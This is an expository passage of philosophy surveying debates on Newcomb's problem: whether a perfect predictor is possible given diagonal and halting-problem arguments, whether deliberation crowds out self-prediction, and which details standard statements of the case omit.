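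Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, makes a similar complaint about the suggestion that the predictor cannot measure anything with perfect precision. An engineer could build the device to act soon and to tolerate small errors, and the forecast would still fail. Dorst suggests instead that the predictor cannot know the laws. On the Humean view, which he defends, a law of nature is a pattern in everything that ever happens, including what the lamp is going to do. Dorst thinks Garrett and Joaquin (2021) make a compelling case in *Ismael on the Paradox of Predictability* that no explanation is needed, because the story is logically impossible. He would still like an explanation if there is one. It doesn't matter for Newcomb's problem who is right, because everyone agrees that the encounter cannot happen as described.

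The philosopher Victor Gijsbers traces the puzzle to Turing's proof. *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will* (Takács 2024) reports that Gijsbers thinks the predictor need not reveal its forecast or even be inside the universe. If something in the universe can run the predictor's procedure, it can do the opposite of the result, and then even a disembodied observer who relies on that procedure will be wrong. Rummens has replied that this is an artificial mathematical construction with little bearing on people. They disagree partly because they have different devices in mind. The behavior of a lamp with a keyboard is decidable, since a bystander who sees what the forecaster types can say what the lamp will do. A device that has to compute the forecast itself is much closer to Turing's program D.

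Takács thinks the real source is self-prediction. When a person learns what she is going to decide, her brain changes, so the calculation is already out of date. But her decision need not change. Someone who learns that she is going to order paella may still order it.

### Askell's rebel

Askell (2019), in *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, puts the argument in terms of deliberation. According to the argument, some of a free agent's choices cannot be predicted, even by someone who knows everything about her and her situation, and even if she decides without any randomness.

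Askell's example is Bob, who likes to rebel. A machine predicts his behaviour with 99 per cent accuracy as long as he doesn't see its predictions. When he does see one, he does the predicted action if the machine gives it a probability below 50 per cent, and refuses otherwise. If the machine puts the chance that he will leave the room at 80 per cent, he stays, and if it puts the chance at 30 per cent, he leaves. Giving probabilities instead of definite predictions therefore doesn't solve the problem. The example rests on three assumptions that conflict with one another, namely that one process accurately predicts every process, that another always departs from the prediction it receives, and that the second process receives the first one's predictions.

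We respond to the halting problem by giving up the perfect predictor. In the grandfather paradox, where a time traveller sets out to kill his grandfather before his father's conception, people usually conclude instead that the rebellion would somehow fail. Askell finds it hard to believe that Bob could not rebel against other people's predictions, and so is inclined to accept that no one can always predict people like Bob. This does not worry Askell much, since it is not surprising that predictions often go wrong when they affect what they are about.

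Bob's sudden change at 50 per cent is important. The economist Herbert Simon showed that a pollster can sometimes publish an accurate forecast even though it will change people's votes, by choosing a figure that will be right once they have reacted to it. Scriven replied that this can fail if the reaction is abrupt. Suppose a candidate would get 52 per cent of the vote without a published forecast, but supporters making up 3 per cent of the electorate will desert him if a forecast has him winning. If the pollster forecasts a win, the candidate gets 49 per cent and loses, and if the pollster forecasts a defeat, the candidate gets 52 per cent and wins. When voters react gradually, however, some forecast will come true.

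Askell's machine becomes unreliable when somebody shows Bob its output, so it is a little misleading to say that deliberation limits prediction in his case. He presumably deliberates just as much when he hasn't seen the output, and then the machine is right 99 times in 100. With its output hidden, the machine would make an excellent Predictor for Newcomb's problem.

### Why the box is opaque

To defeat a predictor in this way, the chooser must be willing to defy the forecast, have access to it before she chooses, and have enough time and computing power to act on it. Bob needs very little computing power because the researchers show him the number. Scriven's chooser needs a great deal because she has to work out the forecast herself.

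In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, the box is opaque, nobody tells the chooser what the Predictor forecast, and she does not know the details of its method. She might hope to reproduce the forecast, as Scriven's chooser does, but she would need the Predictor's measurements of her brain and its theory of psychology, and she would have to repeat in an hour what may have taken it weeks. Scriven thought that God could know what we will do only by keeping us from knowing what he knows or by taking away our ability to defy him. The opaque box meets the first of these conditions. The diagonal argument also does not apply to the God of Craig's discussion, so long as he keeps his forecast to himself.

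Coelho's chooser seemed to get access by watching her own intentions, and Slimepriestess (2022), in *Breaking Newcomb's Problem with Non-Halting states*, proposes a similar plan. If the chooser predicts that the large box is empty, she will take only that box. An accurate Predictor will then have filled it, so she can take both after all. A commenter replied that this gravely misunderstands the original problem. The boxes are already full or empty when she starts reasoning, and the plan sends her round in a circle until she gets tired or runs out of time and takes something. The Predictor forecast that final choice, not her intentions along the way. Lewis and Richardson made the same point about Scriven's chooser, who reproduces and defies the predictor's final prediction, however many times the predictor reverses itself.

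She could also toss a coin, which Scriven recommends to anyone who cannot work out the forecast. But in Nozick's version the Being leaves the large box empty if it foresees the toss, so making her act unpredictable in this way will probably cost her the million.

Suppose she really can out-calculate the Predictor, a case known on LessWrong as Agent Simulates Predictor. Before choosing, she runs the Predictor's program and learns the forecast. She then knows what the large box contains, so it seems she should take both boxes whatever the forecast is. A Predictor that knows this about her will forecast two-boxing, and she will leave with $1,000, while a chooser who was worse at calculating might have left with a million. Access to the forecast can therefore be bad for the chooser. Nesov suggests that she should arrange her reasoning so that she cannot learn the forecast before she decides,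 but he offers this only as a sketch and lists a proof that it works among the open problems.

### A contrarian with transparent boxes

When both boxes are transparent, the chooser does have access. Suppose that the Predictor fills the large box if and only if it forecasts that she will take just that box. She sees whether the million is there, so she knows the forecast. There are four ways in which she could respond to what she sees:

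| If she sees the million | If she sees the large box empty | Forecasts that would come true |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | Takes one box | One-boxing |
| Takes both | Takes both | Two-boxing |
| Takes one box | Takes both | Either |
| Takes both | Takes one box | Neither |

The chooser in the bottom row behaves like the lamp, but she responds to the boxes instead of the keyboard. If the Predictor forecasts one-boxing, she sees the million and takes both boxes. If it forecasts two-boxing, she sees an empty box and takes only that box, leaving the $1,000 behind. Either forecast is wrong, so a version of the problem that lets her play is inconsistent if the Predictor puts in the million exactly when it forecasts one-boxing and is never wrong about anyone. If the Predictor is merely very reliable, the problem is consistent, and she is one of the people it gets wrong.

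The contrarian's behavior makes little sense if she only wants money. Once she sees that the box is empty, taking it alone costs her $1,000, and both CDT and EDT recommend taking both boxes whatever she sees. A theory that evaluates whole policies in advance, such as FDT, might recommend her policy, but only if the Predictor forecasts one-boxing when no forecast would be right. She then gets $1,001,000, the best result in the game. If the Predictor forecasts two-boxing by default, she gets nothing. The problem is usually stated without specifying this default, which is needed if contrarians are to play.

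A small change to the rule removes the contradiction. In the transparent version that separates FDT from the older theories, the Predictor forecasts only what the contrarian would do if she saw both boxes full. She would take both, including the $1,000, so the Predictor correctly leaves the large box empty. She sees this and takes only the empty box, but that does not make the forecast wrong. The change does make the Predictor's record harder to check, because nobody who finds the large box empty ever faces the situation that the forecast was about.

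### Does the problem assume a solution to the halting problem?

Critics in online discussions often argue that Newcomb's problem is incoherent because its Predictor could not exist. They reason that a chooser could follow any program, so a Predictor who can forecast any chooser would have to solve the halting problem, which Turing proved no algorithm can do.

But Turing's theorem rules out a single program that is right about every program, however long those programs run. The Predictor only has to forecast the choices of the people or machines that actually play, and they have to choose at some point. Suppose every chooser is a program that gets at most T steps to decide and wins nothing if it takes longer. The Predictor can then run an exact copy of the program, with the same inputs, for T steps and see what it does. If the program contains nothing random, this forecast is always right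 and arrives in a finite time.

A contrarian program cannot defeat this Predictor by simulating it. Suppose the program could work out the forecast within its T steps and then do the opposite. The copy runs the same program, so it would also do the opposite of the forecast. But the forecast is a record of what the copy did, so it would have to be the opposite of itself. The program therefore cannot finish the calculation in time. The Predictor succeeds without contradiction because it can keep computing after the program's time is up. Lewis and Richardson said this kind of inequality in computing power would let a predictor succeed.

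Some critics reply that a person thinking about Newcomb's problem can keep inventing strategies to beat the Predictor, someone would then have to improve the Predictor to handle them, and so on without end. This describes a contest between a designer of strategies and a designer of Predictors, but the chooser in the problem faces one particular Predictor and has to make a decision.

Another reason Turing's theorem does not apply directly to real machines is that their memory is finite. Bergstra and Ponse observe that whether a program will stop is then always decidable. A machine with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states, so if it runs for more than 2ⁿ steps without input, it must have repeated a state and will loop forever. In practice, a deadline is a more useful limit than the number of states, since 300 bits already allow more states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

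Bergstra and Ponse also build a formal model of Newcomb's problem, in which one component forecasts another. Its outcomes are numbered from 1 to 4, in the same order as the four prizes in the original. If the forecast and the choice are independent, the reply corresponding to two-boxing is better either way, giving 4 instead of 3 or 2 instead of 1. If the forecast must match the choice, only 3 and 2 remain possible, and one-boxing gives the 3. Both versions are mathematically well defined, so a forecaster and a chooser can be part of the same consistent scenario.

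Finally, the diagonal argument puts no limit on how often a predictor can be right overall. If one player in twenty found out the forecast and defied it, and the Predictor was right about all the others, it would still be right 95 per cent of the time.

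## Whether an agent can predict its own choice while deliberating

Even if an outside Predictor can forecast the chooser well, it does not follow that she can forecast herself. Many philosophers hold that while she is still making up her mind, she cannot also treat her choice as something to predict. In Isaac Levi's slogan, deliberation crowds out prediction. This matters for Newcomb's problem because her choice and the contents of the opaque box are correlated. If she may not have a probability for what she will do, she may also have to do without one for what the box contains. (Nor could she escape Maitzen and Wilson's regress by giving one-boxing a probability of 0.5.)

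### A weak thesis and a strong one

Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, proposed that a good decision model should contain no probabilities for the acts the agent is choosing between, apart from trivial ones such as the probability of an act given that same act. An act here is anything the model treats as fully under the agent's control. Spohn thought almost everyone would find it absurd to have probabilities for things they can bring about as they please. When people say they are unlikely to wear shorts outdoors next winter, he took them to mean that they are unlikely to be in a situation where wearing shorts would be best, since the weather will probably be cold and nobody will pay them 1,000 marks to do it. He considered the remark out of place once they have to decide whether to wear the shorts.

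Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), separates two claims:

- **Weak thesis:** a deliberating agent does not give any of her options a probability of 0 or 1.
- **Strong thesis:** a deliberating agent does not give her options any probabilities at all.

Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, defends both theses but slightly corrects the first. He requires only that each option remain a serious possibility for the agent, because a probability of 1 does not always mean certainty. In an endless series of fair coin tosses, for example, the share of heads will approach one half with probability 1, but it could fail to. He applies both theses only to the choice the agent is making now, and lets her have probabilities for her later choices and for other people's.

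The strong thesis is a serious threat to Newcomb's problem, but the weak thesis does little harm, since a chooser who is certain she will take both boxes has finished deliberating. The weak thesis does have an odd consequence if, as Levi holds, an option the agent is sure she will not take is no longer available to her, even if she knows she could take it. A chooser who knows she follows CDT and has worked out what it recommends would then have only one option.

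### What a bet on your own act reveals

Bets are a traditional way of measuring belief. Suppose a ticket pays $200 if it rains tomorrow, and you would be equally willing to buy or sell it for $90. Your betting rate for rain is 90/200, so on the usual view your probability for rain is 0.45.

Spohn argued that this method fails when the bet is about your own act. In Rabinowicz's reconstruction, you can do A or B, and you prefer B by $4. Someone offers you a ticket that pays a prize if you do A.

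| Price | Prize | Price ÷ prize | Gain if you do A | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $15 | 0.67 | $5 | Buy the ticket and do A |
| $4 | $6 | 0.67 | $2 | Refuse the ticket and do B |
| $90 | $95 | 0.95 | $5 | Buy the ticket and do A |

The first two tickets offer the same odds, yet you should buy one and refuse the other. You should also buy the third, although its odds are much worse than the second's. The right choice depends only on whether the gain is more than $4, so your response shows which act pays best, but not how likely you thought you were to do A.

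Levi has a related argument. Suppose an agent prefers a to b, and someone offers her a ticket that pays $100 if she does a. She can buy the ticket and do a, so even at a price of $100 she loses nothing. Her betting rate for a is therefore 1. If betting rates are probabilities, she is certain that she will do a, and by the weak thesis b is no longer an option. The only options left are the ones a rational agent would choose, so principles of rational choice never have anything to rule out. Levi finds this unacceptable, though not contradictory, and avoids it by denying that the agent has probabilities for a and b.

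Rabinowicz objects that Levi has shown only that an agent would accept the ticket together with doing *a*. A motorist stuck behind a slow vehicle may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but he should not accelerate if he doubts that he will change lanes. An agent with any doubt that she will do *a* likewise should not pay $100 for a ticket that can at best return her money. Levi replies that buying the ticket and doing *a* is a single option under her control, so she can have no such doubt. To consider the ticket on its own, she would have to stop deliberating about *a*.

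Rabinowicz eventually grants much of this. He accepts that if probabilities are betting rates, a deliberating agent has none for her options. But he concludes that probabilities are not always betting rates, because offering someone a bet on an event can change how likely the event is. Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, gives the example of being highly confident of falling asleep tonight, but much less confident after accepting a bet that pays a million dollars for doing so. People still have opinions about whether they will sleep tonight, but such a bet is a bad way to measure them.

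Rabinowicz also describes a kind of bet that might avoid the problem. The agent agrees to a price for the ticket before she learns whether she will have to buy it or sell it. If she has no idea which it will be, the agreement gives her no motive to do A or to avoid it. Suppose the ticket pays $100 if she does A, and her probability for A is 0.7. At a price of $60 she would expect to lose $10 if she had to sell, and at $80 she would expect to lose $10 if she had to buy. She expects no loss either way only if the price is $70, so an agent who judges each price by its worst case would agree only to $70, which matches her probability. The argument depends on a disputed rule for choosing under uncertainty, and Rabinowicz admits that the bet would hardly ever work in practice. But it shows that a probability for one's own act could have some connection with betting.

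### Whether act credences are any use

Spohn's other argument, which does not involve bets, is that an agent can choose well without knowing how likely she is to perform each act. She needs to know what each act would lead to and how much she would like it. For example, EDT's calculation for Newcomb's problem gives the same result whichever act she thinks she will probably perform. Levi agrees, and calls credences about one's own acts a "useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation. His claim is much weaker than his slogan suggests, however, because he allows that an agent could have these credences without being incoherent, so long as she did not use them to work out expected values.

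Rabinowicz answers that a useless belief may still be harmless. If you have good evidence about what you are going to do, starting to deliberate is no reason to discard it. Credences about your own acts may also be useful, for example in identifying unattractive options that are not worth much thought. They also help to explain unstable decisions, such as that of the servant fleeing from Death, who becomes more confident that Death is in a city as he leans towards going there. Spohn replied that decision theory is not meant to describe the process of deliberation.

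Some theorists do want it to describe that process. In a model by Brian Skyrms, an agent starts with credences about what she will do, uses them to calculate expected utilities, and then becomes more confident that she will take the options that look better. She repeats this until she settles on one. A follower of CDT who reasons like this about Newcomb's problem becomes steadily more confident that she will two-box and, unlike the servant, never has a reason to become less confident.

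Hájek adds that act credences could exist even if they had no role in decision theory. Leonard Savage's classic theory gives no role to an agent's preferences about states of the world that her acts cannot affect, but people still have such preferences, for example when they hope for good weather.

### Gaifman's acyclicity principle

In *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, Gaifman (1999) gives a different reason for keeping forecasts of one's own choice out of deliberation. In one of his puzzles, Adam may take either one or both of two boxes that contain $10 each. Mr. Z., whom Adam trusts completely, promises him a $100 bonus if he acts irrationally. Taking one box looks irrational, but if it would earn the bonus, it is rational, and so it does not earn the bonus. The same happens if he takes both. Gaifman compares the promise to the Liar sentence. Once Adam has chosen,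 onlookers can say whether he met the condition, but he cannot use the promise as a reason while he is choosing, so he should ignore it and take the $20.

In another puzzle, Clive asks Eve to lend him $1,000. Cassandra, an excellent judge of people, warns Eve that he will probably not repay it, and also predicts that Eve will lend him the money anyway. Eve gives Cassandra's opinion a weight of 0.8 and her own earlier opinion a weight of 0.2. With Gaifman's figures, lending then has an expected utility of −0.86 and refusing has 0, so Eve should refuse. But if she refuses, Cassandra's second prediction is wrong. Eve then lowers the weight she gives Cassandra's opinion to 0.7, which raises the expected utility of lending to +0.36. If she lends the money, Cassandra's second prediction is right, so Eve raises the weight and lending looks like a mistake again.

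Gaifman's *acyclicity principle* is meant to prevent such loops. An agent's reasons for choosing an option may refer to the options, but not in any essential way to her choosing one of them. He makes an exception for signals to other people, such as meeting a friend at the airport so that the friend will know you chose to come. An estimate of how likely the agent is to choose an option refers to her choosing it, so the principle excludes it from her reasons. The principle does not apply to someone who has decided to toss a coin, because she has already made her choice and can give the outcome a probability like anyone else.

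Gaifman thinks the principle supports Levi and Spohn. But the principle restricts only Eve's reasons, so she could still have an opinion about what she will do, as long as she doesn't base her decision on it. She can also escape the loop without ignoring Cassandra's prediction, by evaluating each option on the supposition that she takes it. If she lends the money, Cassandra's weight is above 0.8 and lending is worth less than −0.86. If she refuses, she gets 0. So she should refuse, which is also Gaifman's answer, though she may regret it a little afterwards. EDT treats Newcomb's problem the same way.

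### Hájek's case against the strong thesis

Suppose that at lunch you think you are 50 per cent likely to order red wine tonight. According to the strong thesis, this credence disappears when you start to deliberate at 7 pm, and a new one appears when you have decided. Hájek objects that people should revise their credences only in response to evidence, and you have learned nothing at 7 pm that would justify the change. The thesis also rules out some credences about other people. If you are choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and you are sure that your wife will worry if and only if you go to Iraq, then you cannot have a credence about whether she will worry while you deliberate. It would also be strange if a careful forecast of what some agent will do had to vanish when you discovered that the agent is you.

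Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, reply that such gaps are common. In their example, Miss Marple was 75 per cent sure before lunch that the butler did it. At lunch she found new evidence, and she is now thinking it over. Reporting her credence as 75 per cent would be misleading, but she does not have a new figure yet. The example makes gaps seem less mysterious, but Marple has new evidence to work through and the wine drinker may have none. It would also not be irrational for Marple to give a rough figure if somebody asked.

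Hájek then answers the arguments for the thesis. Huw Price had argued that an agent has no evidence, from her own point of view, about what she will choose. Hájek replies that she can remember what she chose in similar situations and can notice a slight inclination that nobody else can see. Price also argued that her authority over her own acts overrides any prediction. Hájek replies that this authority would make her better placed than onlookers to have a credence about her choice, so they should be the ones to hesitate. Jennie Louise considered the argument that deliberating treats you as an agent, while predicting treats you as an object pushed around by causes. But your friends can predict what you will do by imagining themselves in your position, without denying that you are an agent.

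Hájek responds to Levi's argument that principles of choice would have nothing to rule out. He points out that a rational person need not be certain that she will act rationally. Even if she is certain of that, she may not yet know which option is rational, and she deliberates to find out. Levi could reply that an ideally rational agent would see the answer at once, but then she would not deliberate at all, and the thesis would not apply to her. This seems to me the most damaging of Hájek's replies, because it does not depend on any view about bets or free will.

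In *Deliberation and prediction*, Vavova accepts many of these replies but thinks Hájek overlooks a puzzle. Suppose one runner has kept only 30 per cent of her exercise resolutions and is deciding whether to train for a marathon. Another is sure to train but has only a 30 per cent chance of getting a place through the race's lottery. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both, but only the first runner can change her chances by deciding to keep training. If she treats her record like lottery odds, she treats her training as if it were not up to her, and may bring about her own failure. Vavova concludes that deliberation makes prediction more complicated but not impossible. Track records still matter, because a smoker who knows how often people fail to quit can arrange for support.

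Vavova's puzzle concerns acts that are hard to follow through on, and it barely arises in Newcomb's problem, where anyone can pick up one box and leave the other. Even if nine in ten people like the chooser take both boxes, she can still take just one.

### How much of the dispute is about words

The philosopher James Joyce, who defends CDT, holds that deliberation requires prediction. On his account, as described in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price, 2019), an agent's beliefs about her own decisions are self-fulfilling, because she decides on something by becoming certain that she will decide on it. Her confidence that she will choose an option rises and falls with how good the option looks, and at every stage that confidence is evidence for itself. She may therefore ignore any earlier evidence about what she is likely to do, such as her past record. Joyce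 calls this *evidential autonomy*. He agrees with Levi that "I will probably do this, so I should" is always a bad argument.

Liu and Price think that Joyce and Levi disagree mainly about terms. Joyce counts a half-formed intention as a kind of belief, and Levi does not. Both accept that an agent making up her mind does not do so by looking at ordinary evidence about herself. Frank Ramsey, who pioneered the measurement of belief through choices, had already described an act as something "it is within our power to make true or false". In Ramsey's model the strong thesis holds, because a bet on your own choice adds a reward to one option. But the thesis fails if we change the model slightly, so that your phone forecasts your behaviour and supplies a probability whenever you lack one. You and the phone together then have credences about what you are about to do.

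In *Heart of DARCness*, Liu and Price look for a version of the thesis that does not depend on such details. They start from an observation developed by the philosopher Richard Moran. If someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you normally think about the weather, not about your own mind. Likewise, if the owner of a guest house asks whether you will have toast, you think about whether to have it. If she also asks whether you expect to order toast, she is in effect repeating the question. So a deliberating agent does not work out what she will do from evidence about herself, as an observer would. But Liu and Price allow the agent to have a credence reached by deliberating, such as "probably both boxes, the way this is going".

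That is a large concession, since it lets the chooser in Newcomb's problem have some probability for her own act. But it does not quite settle the dispute, because Levi also forbids her to use that probability to calculate expected values. Whether she needs to use it that way depends on which decision theory she follows.

### What the strong thesis would mean for Newcomb's problem

EDT needs the probability that the box is full given that the chooser one-boxes. If a conditional probability is by definition a ratio, she cannot have this one without a probability for one-boxing. Spohn rejected Richard Jeffrey's version of EDT because it gives probabilities to acts. But he praised a model by Peter Fishburn that avoids them by giving each act its own list of probabilities for the outcomes. For Newcomb's problem, the list for one-boxing would give 0.9 to a full box and 0.1 to an empty one, and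 the list for two-boxing would reverse these figures. The expected values are still $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing. Rabinowicz and Hájek also think that conditional probabilities can exist without the ratio. EDT is therefore compatible with the strong thesis, though not in Jeffrey's original form.

However, it matters how the story describes the Predictor's accuracy. Levi takes a good Predictor to be one whose forecasts usually come true, which concerns the probability of the choice given the forecast. EDT uses the probability of the forecast given the choice. To get from one to the other, the chooser needs an unconditional probability for the forecast. Suppose each kind of forecast comes true 90 per cent of the time. If she thinks a one-boxing forecast is 50 per cent likely, her probability that the box is full, given that she one-boxes, is 90 per cent. If she thinks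 it is 10 per cent likely, that probability is 50 per cent. But these assumptions also commit her to probabilities of 50 and 18 per cent, respectively, for one-boxing, which is incompatible with the strong thesis.

CDT has a more direct problem, because its formula uses p, the unconditional probability that the box is full. Spohn showed that a probability for anything correlated with an act fixes a probability for the act. With R at 0.9, the probability of one-boxing is (p − 0.1)/0.8, so a chooser who sets p at 0.3 must think she is 25 per cent likely to one-box. If she is not allowed a probability for one-boxing, she is not allowed a value for p either. She does not need one in the usual story, since two-boxing is $1,000 better whatever p is. But for the servant fleeing from Death, which city is better depends on where Death probably is, and that depends on where the servant will probably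 go. He therefore cannot use CDT's formula to choose a city without credences about his own acts.

Levi concludes that Newcomb's problem is not a proper decision problem and does not bring CDT into conflict with its rivals. This conclusion follows only for some formulations. The strong thesis would rule out a version in which the chooser learns how likely the box is to be full, and it would leave EDT without an answer in a version that specifies only how often each kind of forecast comes true. But Neal and others specify the predictor's accuracy given the choice. Neither the expected-value argument for one-boxing nor the dominance argument for two-boxing then needs act credences. The theories that survive, in Levi's view, evaluate an act by the probabilities of its consequences given that act, so they would recommend one-boxing in this version.

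## Information the cases leave out

Many versions of Newcomb's problem specify only that the Predictor is almost always right. In *Newcomb's many problems* (1978, first published in 1975), Levi objected that this does not give EDT enough information. Later writers have found other missing details, mostly about what the chooser knows about herself.

### What "almost always right" can mean

Suppose that 1,000 people play and 990 of them take both boxes. A Predictor who says "both" every time is right about 99 per cent of the players, and wrong about every one-boxer. Now take a second Predictor, who is right about all ten one-boxers but wrong about ten of the two-boxers. This one is also right 99 per cent of the time. If the next player treats the record as a guide to her own case, the two Predictors give her very different figures:

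| | Always says "both" | Misses ten two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| Right overall | 99% | 99% |
| Chance of a full box if she one-boxes | 0 | 100% |
| Chance of a full box if she two-boxes | 0 | about 1% |
| EDT's value for one-boxing | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| EDT's value for two-boxing | $1,000 | about $11,100 |

EDT recommends two-boxing against the first Predictor and one-boxing against the second. Its recommendation depends on the *gap*, which is the probability that the opaque box is full if she one-boxes minus the probability that it is full if she two-boxes. One-boxing gives up a guaranteed $1,000, so EDT recommends it only if the gap multiplied by $1,000,000 is more than $1,000, which requires a gap above 0.001. If the Predictor correctly predicts 90 per cent of one-boxers and 90 per cent of two-boxers, the gap is 0.9 − 0.1, or 0.8. If the Predictor always says "both", the gap is zero.

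Neal quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who at first saw no puzzle in how a Predictor could be right 90 per cent of the time. He assumed that almost everyone would take both boxes, so the Predictor could safely predict "both" every time. Stalnaker later admitted that he was wrong about how people choose, but his reasoning shows that a high overall success rate is weak evidence of skill.

Neal answers Levi by requiring the Predictor to be equally accurate for one-boxers and two-boxers, because that measures the Predictor's skill regardless of how many players there are of each kind. This resolves Levi's objection for anyone who accepts the requirement. It also implies that Levi was right about stories that mention only a long run of successes, since they are incomplete.

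Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, model the problem with Bayes nets, which are diagrams showing which uncertain quantities depend on which, with probabilities attached. They argue that the expected-value and dominance arguments assume different nets for the choice and the forecast, and they prove that the two nets are incompatible. On their view, the arguments conflict only if someone is careless about which net applies. Neal interprets one net as making the forecast accurate given the choice, and the other as making the forecast and the choice statistically independent.

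If that is right, the second net doesn't describe Newcomb's problem, because a Predictor whose forecasts are independent of people's choices has no skill. But two-boxers don't need that net. As Neal points out, the forecast can depend on the choice statistically without depending on it causally, and CDT requires only causal independence. For example, the chooser in the reply to Maitzen and Wilson thinks she is as likely to one-box as to two-box, and she faces a Predictor with an accuracy of 0.9. EDT uses her 90 per cent chance of a full box given that she one-boxes. CDT uses her overall chance of a full box, which is 50 per cent, and values one-boxing at $500,000 and two-boxing at $501,000. Both percentages come from the same set of beliefs, so the theories' disagreement isn't due to carelessness about the probabilities.

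Wolpert and Benford add that the paradox and its resolution stay the same if the algorithm makes its "prediction" after the choice. Before agreeing, a two-boxer would want to know whether the algorithm checks which boxes she took and fills the opaque one accordingly. If it does, one-boxing causes the million to be there, and CDT recommends one-boxing too, even though the statistical link between choice and contents could be exactly as strong as before.

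### What a complete description contains

Neal lists thirteen conditions that a proper Newcomb problem has to meet, and thinks most people who have considered the problem would accept them. Two are that the players are human and that they keep the money they take. The table summarizes the others, with an example of what each excludes.

| Condition | What it excludes |
|---|---|
| The players include one-boxers, two-boxers and people who think carefully | A game in which everybody chooses alike |
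| The Predictor is part of the physical world | A being who sees the future |
| The examination leaves the player's thinking as it was | Hypnosis |
| Nobody can change the contents after the forecast | Mackie's trapdoor |
| She then has plenty of time to think, and may change her mind | Slezak's electrodes, which leave her less than half a second |
| The accuracy is R for one-boxers and for two-boxers | Always saying "both" |
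| She knows the set-up and R, and has good evidence for them | Doubts about whether the Predictor is any good |
| Nothing else she knows changes the chance that the forecast is right, given her choice | A player who can work out her own forecast |
| She cares only about money, and values each dollar equally | Asimov's vote for free will |
| Only this one game matters to her | Building a reputation for later games |

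The condition about time matters because the player must do some thinking too late to influence the forecast, and EDT and CDT conflict only over that thinking. One author gave the player only a minute. Neal remarks that the paper clearly took longer than a minute to write, so it would refute itself if its argument really needed that limit.

The players don't all have to be rational. If they were, they would all make the same choice, and predicting it would take no skill. Neal also allows a few players to have strange desires or delusions, and the probabilities to differ slightly from R. But the conditions must hold for people who follow the theories the problem is supposed to test.

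These conditions do not say how the Predictor works. *Newcomb's problem as an epistemic Rorschach test*, a post on LessWrong, attributes much of the disagreement to this omission, because readers supply a mechanism of their own. It compares a PhD student from the local university who has somehow got 1,000 predictions right with a superintelligence that has the same record. You might treat the two differently. But the mechanism can affect EDT's recommendation only by changing the gap, and CDT's only by giving the choice some influence over the contents. Once the story has fixed both, neither theory uses any further detail about how the Predictor works.

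The mechanism matters to anyone who, like Sjölander, judges theories by how much their followers win. Two Predictors could satisfy every condition in the table with the same R even if only one of them would notice if the player changed her theory.

### A chooser who knows her own category

Neal regards one condition as crucial, namely that nothing the chooser knows about herself should change the chance that the forecast is right, given her choice. If B stands for everything she knows, the requirement is:

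Pr(forecast is right, given one-boxing and B) = Pr(forecast is right, given two-boxing and B) = R

The agent's background information, B, includes the set-up and facts about herself. She may know, for example, that she lives in Paris, that she hated her decision theory course, that she has a headache, and that she was leaning towards one box a minute ago. An outside observer who knows nothing about her except her choice can use the Predictor's record. She can do the same only if none of these facts makes her a special case.

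The condition fails badly if the Predictor sorts people into categories and the agent knows both her own category and what the Predictor forecasts for it. Sorting of this kind can produce quite accurate forecasts. Suppose the Predictor forecasts one-boxing for one in ten of the people in her category, picked at random. Then the chance that her box is full is 0.1 whatever she does, and the forecast is right with probability 0.1 if she one-boxes and 0.9 if she two-boxes. Since the gap between her chances of a full box under the two choices is zero, EDT, like CDT, recommends taking both boxes.

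Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, describe a case like this, apparently without meaning to. Two contestants on a game show have been interviewed beforehand by Cassandra, an oracle who is right 99 per cent of the time. The first, a single working parent of three, takes one box because most people who do so win the million, and she wins it too. The second is a graduate student in philosophy. When the host asks whether Cassandra knew that she studied philosophy, she answers that it was the only thing Cassandra asked her about. She takes both boxes, reasoning that the contents are already fixed, and finds the opaque box empty.

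Neal points out that the second contestant has very good reason to take both boxes, although the scene is meant to make two-boxers look foolish. She has just heard her classmates scoff at the first contestant, so she knows how philosophy students choose. She also knows that Cassandra had no other evidence. She can therefore tell that the opaque box is empty before she decides, and under EDT, too, she should take the $1,000.

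Viger and colleagues think she should have taken one box anyway. They argue that a rational decision has to fit with the rest of a person's mind, so her psychological make-up is a common cause of her choice and of Cassandra's forecast. They compare a decision to a golf swing. The follow-through comes after the ball has left the club, but a golfer who plans to leave it out will keep hitting bad shots, because the parts of a swing can't be separated. However, the plan spoils the shot because it is in place before the club reaches the ball. The comparison therefore supports being, at the time of Cassandra's interview, the sort of person who will one-box, which followers of CDT can accept. It doesn't show that anything the golfer does once the ball is in the air affects where it lands.

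They also deny that the second contestant would have left with nothing if she had taken one box. They argue that if she had chosen differently, her make-up would have been different, and so would the forecast. This is hard to believe in their own example, because Cassandra asked only whether the contestant studied philosophy. The forecast would have been different only if the contestant had not been a philosophy student.

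Neal tries to fix the scenario by supposing that the second contestant has only just started her philosophy degree, after a career in military intelligence, and has never heard what philosophers think about the problem. She can then treat her own choice as evidence of what philosophy students generally do, and so of what Cassandra forecast. But if she thinks her old career makes her an unusual philosophy student, she may doubt that Cassandra's record applies to her, and the condition fails again for a different reason.

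Neal calculates how much this sort of self-knowledge matters in some cases where the Predictor has an accuracy of 0.7. If the chooser doesn't know her category and has no other relevant information about herself, the chance that the forecast is right is exactly 0.7 for her too. Suppose instead that there are two categories, and she knows which one she is in but has no idea how common one-boxing is in either. If the categories are equally large, the chance is still 0.7. If one contains 80 per cent of players and the other 20 per cent, it is about 0.72 for someone in the larger category and 0.63 for someone in the smaller. Private facts can have a bigger effect. If she knows something about herself that the Predictor doesn't use, and that is true of only a fifth of players, the chance can drop to 0.56.

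Strictly speaking, the condition fails in all the cases where the figure moves away from 0.7, but EDT and CDT still conflict in them. Even at 0.56, the gap is about 0.12, more than a hundred times the gap required for EDT to recommend one-boxing. The conflict ends when the contestant has information that makes her choice useless as evidence, as the second contestant did. Neal suggests that a Predictor could guard against this by keeping the categories secret or by choosing ones that people know little about.

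### The tickle defence

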